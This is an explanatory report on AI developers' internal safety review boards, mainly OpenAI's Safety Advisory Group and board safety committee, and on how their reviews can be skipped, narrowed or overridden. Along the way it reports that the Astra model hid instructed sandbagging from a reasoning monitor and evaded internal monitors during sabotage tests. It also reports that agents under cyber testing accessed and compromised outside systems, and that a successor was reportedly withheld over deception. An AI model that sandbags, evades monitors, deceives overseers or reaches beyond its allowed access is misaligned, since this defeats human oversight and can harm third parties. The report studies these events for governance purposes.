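# Internal safety review boards at AI developers: what they are for, how they can be bypassed, and how outsiders would know

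## What is an internal safety review board, and why does a company set one up?

An internal safety review board is a group inside a company that examines the evidence on how dangerous an AI model could be, then approves the model's release, rejects it, or advises the person who decides. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board in 2021 to review frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions another, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a key role in the release of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. Companies call these groups boards, committees, councils or advisory groups, but the name doesn't reliably show what a group can do. This report calls all of them "review bodies".

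A group is a review body if an event, usually a planned release, triggers its work, and if it then receives evidence about the model and gives a decision or recommendation. A particular person must also have to respond to that decision or recommendation, even if only to reject it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, has all four. Its rules are published in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, which safeguards those abilities require, and who decides.

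Any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold triggers a review, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools they had in 2021. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards are also mandatory during development. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally triggers a review. A change to an old model can also trigger one, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then copy and alter).

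The evidence comes in two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and notes on how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the remaining risk. Based on these reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

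All of that goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes the final decision and may reject the SAG's advice, so "has to act" means only that the leader must make a decision. The company's directors can reverse that decision.

The 2021 board is harder to describe. Microsoft (2023), in a submission to the British government, described a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed models once they crossed capability thresholds the two companies had defined together. Staff prepared "detailed artefacts" for the board, recording how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft did not say there what verdicts the board could reach or whom they bound, and without those two facts nobody can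 tell whether a board can stop a deployment or only discuss it.

### What a review body is not

An internal safety review board is separate from the team that runs the tests. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations and wrote a monthly report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed what the team sent it. The company's leadership made the decisions, and the board of directors could overrule the leadership. A decent reason for this split is that people who have spent months building a test are not the best judges of whether it is good enough. OpenAI (2025) kept the distinction in an update on its voluntary commitments, which listed its preparedness, alignment and platform safety teams and then the SAG, set up for "structured oversight and decision making".

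The testing team can change while the review body formally stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A committee of the company's directors oversees the executives, whereas a review body like the SAG works below the executives and sends its advice up to them. In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to make recommendations to the full board on safety decisions across all the company's projects (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was a 90-day examination of the company's processes, rather than of a particular model. In practice, oversight and management can overlap. When the SSC was founded, its four leading members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its other members included the company's heads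 of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security.

Outside advisory councils may have distinguished members but no say over a release. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year, but Google shut it down a week after announcing it, amid protests over who was on it. Axon, which makes police equipment, had an ethics board for three years. Nine of its eleven members resigned when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without asking them first. Schuett and colleagues present both cases as design failures. A more recent council is the "Frontier Risk Council" that OpenAI planned in December 2025. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes it as an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders in to work closely with the company's teams, and that description doesn't mention a vote on launches.

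A council outside the company can still have binding power, though. Meta's Oversight Board is a separate legal entity, and it can overturn the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram because Meta agreed to be bound by its rulings. It does not rule on AI models.

### Why have one?

The people who build and sell a model gain revenue, users and a lead over rivals by launching early. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, most of the injured will be strangers who had no part in the decision and no share in the gain. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and they usually expect a firm left to itself to accept too much of it.

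Schuett and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can push AI companies to cut corners on safety. They cite Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. They add that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. A launch team may therefore sincerely underestimate a danger.

A review body gives someone outside the launch team the job of examining the dangers before a launch. It is unclear how much this helps, since the reviewers work for the same company. Schuett and colleagues think internal boards get information more easily than external ones and understand the company better. But management can dissolve an internal board at will, its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice, and making its decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. The board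 therefore depends on good relations with people whose launches it may need to block.

Companies give several reasons for having a board. The obvious one is to catch dangers before users meet them, and OpenAI wants a "diversity of perspectives" on the SAG so that the evidence gets more than one reading. Another is consistency. Microsoft, writing about its responsible-AI governance as a whole, described setting clear policies, bringing leaders together "to make tough calls", and applying the same rigour across the company. A third is to keep a record. OpenAI promised in 2025 to document the reports the SAG receives, what it decides and why, and to let employees ask for a summary.

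*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that risk-management standards in other industries already require firms to record and review the results of their risk assessments. It adds that a written justification helps people decide well and also signals compliance to a regulator. A record that shows who approved a risky launch can also reassure an official who would otherwise have asked harder questions.

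Critics suspect that the main purpose of these boards is reassurance. "Ethics washing" is the usual term for principles that serve mainly as public relations. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed version of this charge in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They graded how strongly each clause of OpenAI's framework pushes the company towards an action, from allowing it to demanding it. On their reading, the framework requests systematic tests for only a small minority of AI risks and demands none. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), controls the resources for the work, and may reject the SAG's advice or decide without it. Coggins and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies regulate themselves in this way to avoid outside regulation.

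This is a fair reading of the text, but it proves less than the title suggests. No policy that a company writes for itself and can change will "demand" anything in the paper's sense, so part of the finding applies to every voluntary document. A clause that lets the chief executive reject advice is also not evidence that any chief executive has done so.

The evidence about motive is mixed, and the motives probably are too. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the DSB's processes well before any regulation or outside commitment required them, and in the same submission it supported a licensing regime for highly capable models. This fits poorly with wanting only to avoid regulation and somewhat better with wanting to shape it, as a large company might well want to do. Even a board set up for appearances could stop a bad release if it had the power.

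Schuett and colleagues raise a less cynical objection, which is that other teams may check risks less carefully if they know a board will check them too. A board that can do only a quick review would then leave the company worse off than having no board.

### From a private board to a public document

The DSB came first. It reviewed GPT-4 among other models, though some releases went ahead without waiting for its review. The public phase began in July 2023, when several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the first safety framework followed in September. In October, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) told the British government that it was developing one, and in December it published the document that created the SAG.

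At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published detailed policies. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve such policies.

The frameworks have more terms in common than practices. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers don't release a model that reaches a capability threshold, while others require a specified set of protections for it. Many also leave out a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model. "Below the threshold" can therefore mean different things at different companies.

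OpenAI (2026) announced a second document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and recommendations from the SAG inform that justification. The SAG's advice began as a voluntary practice, but it now contributes to a record that the company keeps with regulators in mind. The public sees a different document, the system card, which reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards and is usually published on the day of release.

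Public release has become a less natural point for safety review because companies often use their newest models internally first. Internal deployment means use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, before or without public release. Ziosi and colleagues say that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than on public release, and cite researchers who suspect that governance of those decisions may be largely absent. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) even if the company deploys them only internally, but its 2026 legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

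Events in the summer of 2026 moved the safety question even earlier in development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also changed its approach because preliminary evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that in September the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to get that designation. Later that month, OpenAI's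 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which implies that review should start months before launch.

### Three ways round a review

Bypassing a review means skipping it, deciding that a model falls outside its scope, or overriding its result. An invented company, Tarn, will serve as the example for all three. Tarn's rules require its review board to examine every new model before customers get it, and the chief executive has the final say.

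In a *skip*, a model reaches users before a required review is complete. For example, Tarn's board is due to meet on Thursday. On Monday a rival launches, and that evening a product manager releases Tarn's new model to every paying subscriber. The board meets as planned and finds nothing wrong, but the release was still a skip because nobody knew on Monday that the model was fine.

*Scoping out* is less noticeable. The company interprets or writes its rules so that a model needs no review, or only a lighter one. For example, Tarn retrains its model over the summer, and the model's scores in chemistry and hacking jump. The team numbers the result 3.1 instead of 4, files it as an update, and sends the board a one-page checklist, with all the paperwork in order.

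In an *override*, the board completes its review, but the company goes against its advice. Tarn's reviewers find that an amateur can talk the model out of its refusals in an afternoon, and they advise delaying the launch by a month. The chief executive reads the report, thinks the danger is overstated, and launches on the planned date.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether a model is covered when that is in doubt, so a product team cannot simply declare its own model out of scope. The rules explicitly allow leadership to reject the SAG's advice. Leadership may also decide without the SAG's participation, since the SAG has no power to "filibuster". A launch before the SAG has finished its review might therefore look to outsiders like a skipped review without breaking any rule.

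Coggins and colleagues treat these last two permissions as gaps in the policy, but both have some justification. A company may have to act fast in an emergency, and it would make little sense to let a committee block any decision by failing to act on it. An override also identifies a person who had the advice and decided against it, whereas scoping out may leave only a form marked "update".

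## What happens between a finished model and a release decision?

Recognising a skipped or narrowed review requires knowing what a complete one involves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the steps in order. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example because the company published a lot about the four weeks before the launch.

The current Preparedness Framework is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. No new version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's web page *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers similar ground, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after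 release, but the company presents it as an explanation of its practice. The separate framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in May didn't replace version 2 either, and the company wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### From the trigger to the threshold

A review starts when somebody recognises that a planned deployment falls under the framework. This is easy for a new frontier model and harder for an update. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which nobody can know without testing. The team that made the update has this information first. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can settle a doubtful case only if somebody notices it and brings it to the group.

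Next, OpenAI's evaluation staff run a set of automated tests. If the SAG wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside group. To measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

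OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several examples of how a score can mislead. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when the testers counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

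A score can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

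The most worrying result concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide sandbagging, not that it is inclined to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly, so a low score in any capability report is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

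The staff compile the results into the Capabilities Report, and the SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. This takes judgement, because the capability thresholds are described in words while the tests produce numbers. OpenAI therefore picks "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached the level described. If the automated tests all stay below those scores, the SAG may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. Whoever picks the scores therefore has a lot of influence over the outcome.

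For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability with three new ones. It set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. Astra scored below the threshold on all three new tests. There is little sign that OpenAI made these changes to get a favorable result, although changing the tests and thresholds in the same release invites suspicion. OpenAI said it had begun replacing the tests before it tested Astra, and it published Astra's results on the two old tests, which were also below the old thresholds.

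In cybersecurity, OpenAI seems to have leaned towards caution when it rated Astra Critical. Part of its definition of Critical is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal, and no advice. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, which took Astra another 12 hours to break. Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding as a reason to avoid the Critical label.

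### From the safeguards to the decision

The people who design and test the protections write the Safeguards Report. For each way the model could cause severe harm, they have to support a claim, such as that users can't extract the dangerous ability, that monitors will catch those who try, or that only trustworthy people will have access. They also have to consider harm the model might cause without a malicious user.

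Much of the evidence for Astra was good. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met its criteria for a serious one. Other evidence was less complete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and it cautioned that a short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis. For some requests from software developers, OpenAI's new monitor for misbehaviour by the model can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

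The reviewers have no written standard for how much evidence is enough. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for how likely such harm may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearly better than its predecessor, but argues that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems right, because two honest reviewers could follow the rules, read the same Safeguards Report, and reach opposite conclusions.

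If the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose changes but can't simply reject the launch. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI probably wrote it that way to give launch teams something concrete to fix, but it also shifts the discussion from whether to launch to how.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The SAG may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

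The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision. Version 2 sets no minimum time between the reports and the decision, so reviewers could receive hundreds of pages the night before a launch and still complete every step.

### Publication and reassessment

For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. For models above the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. All of this information comes from the company, which usually publishes it on launch day, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

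The first version of a system card may also need correcting. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Six days after the release, OpenAI added an explanation to the system card's section on alignment tests that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a set of health tests that it had run with the wrong configuration. The company logged these changes with dates, which is good practice, but people who read the card on 3 September saw a less cautious version.

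After a release, useful information comes from monitoring, users, and researchers who find new ways to get more capability out of a model. Version 2 commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but it sets no timetable for testing a released model again. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, European rules require the company to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

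New products can raise the question sooner. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent poses different risks from a chatbot even if both run on the same model, so somebody has to judge whether the original reports still apply.

### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' tests that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet new, stricter security requirements, and let compliant work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until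 the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said that its largest planned run was still on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns, and noted that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical threshold.

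The dates make it doubtful that the Critical rule caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September OpenAI also linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cyber test had compromised another company's systems, though it had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically. The pause shows that someone at OpenAI was willing to stop training, but it is poor evidence that the SAG told them to.

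The large training run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold may not have delayed the version that customers got. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post it said the safeguards were good enough for release, although a new wave of adversarial testing was still in progress. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

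At release, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity tasks. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests that OpenAI reported, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates an attack on a flaw), compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The SAG's judgement about the public launch would therefore have depended heavily on how well OpenAI could control who got which version.

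OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The company had decided it could release the model despite this, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's other tests.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The sentence gives no date and doesn't explicitly state what the SAG recommended. It reads as though the SAG and the leadership agreed, but it would also be true if the SAG had asked for another month before launch.

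There is even less information about the earlier decisions. Version 2 makes the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the SAG presumably made the Critical finding. But OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September never mention the group and use "we" throughout, including for the decisions to pause and restart training.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

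If a model has Critical cyber capability, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not published an update when Astra did.

OpenAI says it met the framework's requirements by strengthening its safeguards. In its August and September posts, it lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. It also says it paused work that didn't comply. It doesn't discuss the instruction to halt.

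Whether OpenAI complied here depends mostly on what "specified" means. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified its Critical controls on 7 August, when it announced the stricter requirements, and after that it could continue any work that met them. Version 2 doesn't oblige the company to publish the standard. OpenAI could add that it didn't confirm the Critical designation until 1 September, when the safeguards were already in place.

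On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until somebody had written a Critical standard and checked the safeguards against it. The late confirmation doesn't help OpenAI much, because version 2 calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development even when the company only forecasts that a model will become Critical. The requirements also seem to have been unfinished in early August. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger ones in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. The security controls in version 2's appendix are for High capability, so outsiders have no Critical standard to compare Astra's safeguards with.

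The stricter reading is closer to how most people would have understood the sentence in 2025. But there is a practical case for what OpenAI did, since a total halt could also have stopped safety research on the model, which the company moved to the secure systems first. "Partial halt" is a fair description, under a standard that OpenAI was still developing and has not published in full.

### Models held back

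Limiting or cancelling a release seems to be better evidence that a review body has some power. Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, but the restriction alone doesn't show who made the decision. A review body like the SAG could recommend such a restriction, and a chief executive or security team could also choose one without any formal review.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the model on safety grounds, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Accounts of the reason differ. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which relied on the *New York Times*, cited deception. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) cited security and expected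 a delay. All three headlines attribute the decision to "OpenAI", which could mean the SAG, the chief executive or the team that built the model.

If deception was the reason, it isn't obvious which requirement the model failed. Version 2 has capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but none for deception. Deception matters there mainly as a weakness in the safeguards. Staff who argue that a dangerously capable model is safe because of its values have to show that it gives very little sign of deceiving or scheming. GPT-6.1 presumably shared Astra's cyber capabilities, so the SAG could have found that argument unconvincing and advised against a launch. But by September OpenAI also had alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Failing those tests could have ended the release before anyone sent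 the SAG a Safeguards Report.

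## Who sits on these bodies, and who can overrule them?

Under OpenAI's rules, which applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can advise against a release, the chief executive can refuse one, and a committee of directors can stop one that the chief executive has approved. In their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic gave the release decision to two named officers, Google DeepMind to internal councils, and Microsoft to the executives in charge of AI governance.

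| Company and document | What triggers a review | Who reviews | Decides or advises | Final say | Who can reverse it | What it promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025, commitments of October 2025) | A deployment that could plausibly cross a capability threshold | The SAG, company leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate | Advises on release | Chief executive or delegate | The directors' safety committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Scope of tests, results and reasons for major deployments; safeguards for models above High |
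| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | A model notably more capable than the last one fully tested | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, using staff reports | Decide | The same two officers | The board, through its general authority over executives | Summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (frameworks of February and September 2025) | A model that reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability | One or more internal councils | Decide whether the safety argument is adequate | The council concerned | Unclear | Unclear |
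| Microsoft (framework of February 2025) | Early tests that suggest a dangerous capability | Staff, then executives for AI governance or their delegates | Staff advise, executives decide | Those executives or delegates | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta (framework of February 2025) | A frontier model that could enable a catastrophe | Senior decision-makers, with advice from experts | Decide | Senior decision-makers, offices unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
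| Amazon (framework of February 2025) | A frontier model that might reach a critical capability threshold | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI (framework of August 2025) | Tests against set limits on risk | Individual "risk owners" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The 2025 documents show how each company divided the work at the time, but different people may decide today. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and other companies may have changed theirs too. "Unclear" means that a point has no dependable public answer, though the company may have disclosed something about it. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, regardless of what they promised before.

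### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the leadership can reappoint them. The position of chair is meant to rotate, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A SAG recommendation may therefore have every member's support, or the chair may have decided it after members disagreed.

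The Preparedness Framework doesn't name any members. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes them as "internal safety leaders". A one-year term lets the company bring in people who know about the newest risks. But a member who wants a second year depends for reappointment on the person whose launches the group reviews, and version 2 doesn't protect members from being removed before the year ends.

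The SAG does more than advise on some questions. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the threshold findings that trigger mandatory safeguards. But version 2 gives the leadership "all final decisions" without explaining whether that includes reversing a threshold finding. If it does, a chief executive could avoid a mandatory safeguard by disagreeing about what the model can do. If the leadership can't reverse these findings, the SAG has a narrow power over the executives.

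Changes to the framework raise a similar problem. The SAG reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides through the usual process. The person the framework is supposed to constrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the board reverses the change. In September 2024 OpenAI had promised a stricter arrangement, in which the directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would approve an integrated safety framework. The SSC may well have approved version 2, but version 2 does not require the SSC to approve the next version, and OpenAI has now promised a rewrite.

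The leadership also controls the budget for safeguards, so the SAG can recommend expensive ones but can't fund them. For example, Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring came with a computing overhead of about 20%.

OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators leaves this arrangement in place. In it, OpenAI wrote that a model "may be approved" once the remaining risk is acceptable, without saying who approves it, and referred readers to the appendix of version 2 for details of how it governs deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the newer framework omits the SAG's responsibility for threat models, thresholds and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but the clearest description of the SAG's job is in version 2, which is harder to enforce.

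OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code of practice, and its own board oversees the most serious risks for that purpose. OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework whether the Irish directors could block a European launch that the chief executive had approved.

### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC has changed a lot since 2024. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* lists five senior employees among its original members, and by April 2025 only two, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs at the company.

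By then OpenAI had already reorganised the committee, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had left it. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named were Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

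The same announcement gave the committee the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, described a narrower role. The SSC could review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, but only the full board could reverse a decision.

The commitments of October 2025 went further than either. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make money for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both reviewed the plan and obtained commitments before letting it go ahead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out Delaware's terms.

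Under those terms, the SSC stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release. In practice, this power is wider than the SAG's, because the SAG's work centers on thresholds. For example, a model that deceives its users could worry the committee even if it scored below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

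The chair of the SSC must be a director of the nonprofit and may not sit on the for-profit company's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. When the for-profit's directors decide on safety and security, they must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

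The rule about the chair addresses the conflict that arises when a director sits on both boards. Such a director may have to consider how a delay would affect revenue and also decide whether to impose it. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. The attorneys general required annual training for directors with both jobs, which seems a rather weak remedy.

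It is less clear how much of this power was new. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He said the committee could "request delays" until the company meets certain conditions. Delaware's wording is stronger, because a committee that can require a delay doesn't need the executives to agree.

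According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements don't fully define the committee's powers but tie them to its practice before the restructuring. An unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice and might settle the matter. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. A dangerous cyber model surely qualifies, but it's unclear whether a military contract does. The group has asked whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

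Delaware's terms also don't specify whether the committee could stop a training run. They give it oversight of both model development and deployment, but the strongest measure they mention is halting a release. That probably looked sufficient in 2025. After a summer in which OpenAI's most serious incident involved unreleased models, it looks like a gap, although "mitigation measures" could be read broadly enough to include stopping a training run.

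### Can the committee use its power?

The best evidence that the SSC can delay a release is sworn testimony. Not For Private Gain recounts that Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, that the SSC had twice formally asked to delay a model. He said that its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

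This suggests the committee is more than decorative. But if the company agreed every time, we can't tell from the testimony what would happen if the company refused. Kolter's account, as reported, also doesn't specify which models were delayed or for how long, and in 2025 he had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

The committee's resources look small next to its authority. In November 2025 it had four members, all part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. It also hadn't appointed a chief executive. The committee may have help that hasn't been made public, since a nonprofit has no particular reason to announce that it hired an analyst, but OpenAI could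 easily say so if it did.

Staff matter because the evidence is hard to interpret. A director who saw only Astra's raw score on the biology test where it refused many questions would have been badly misled. The committee has access to people who understand such details. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from the safety and security teams, and the 2025 terms give the nonprofit access to the for-profit's employees. But those employees work for the executives whose decisions the committee is checking.

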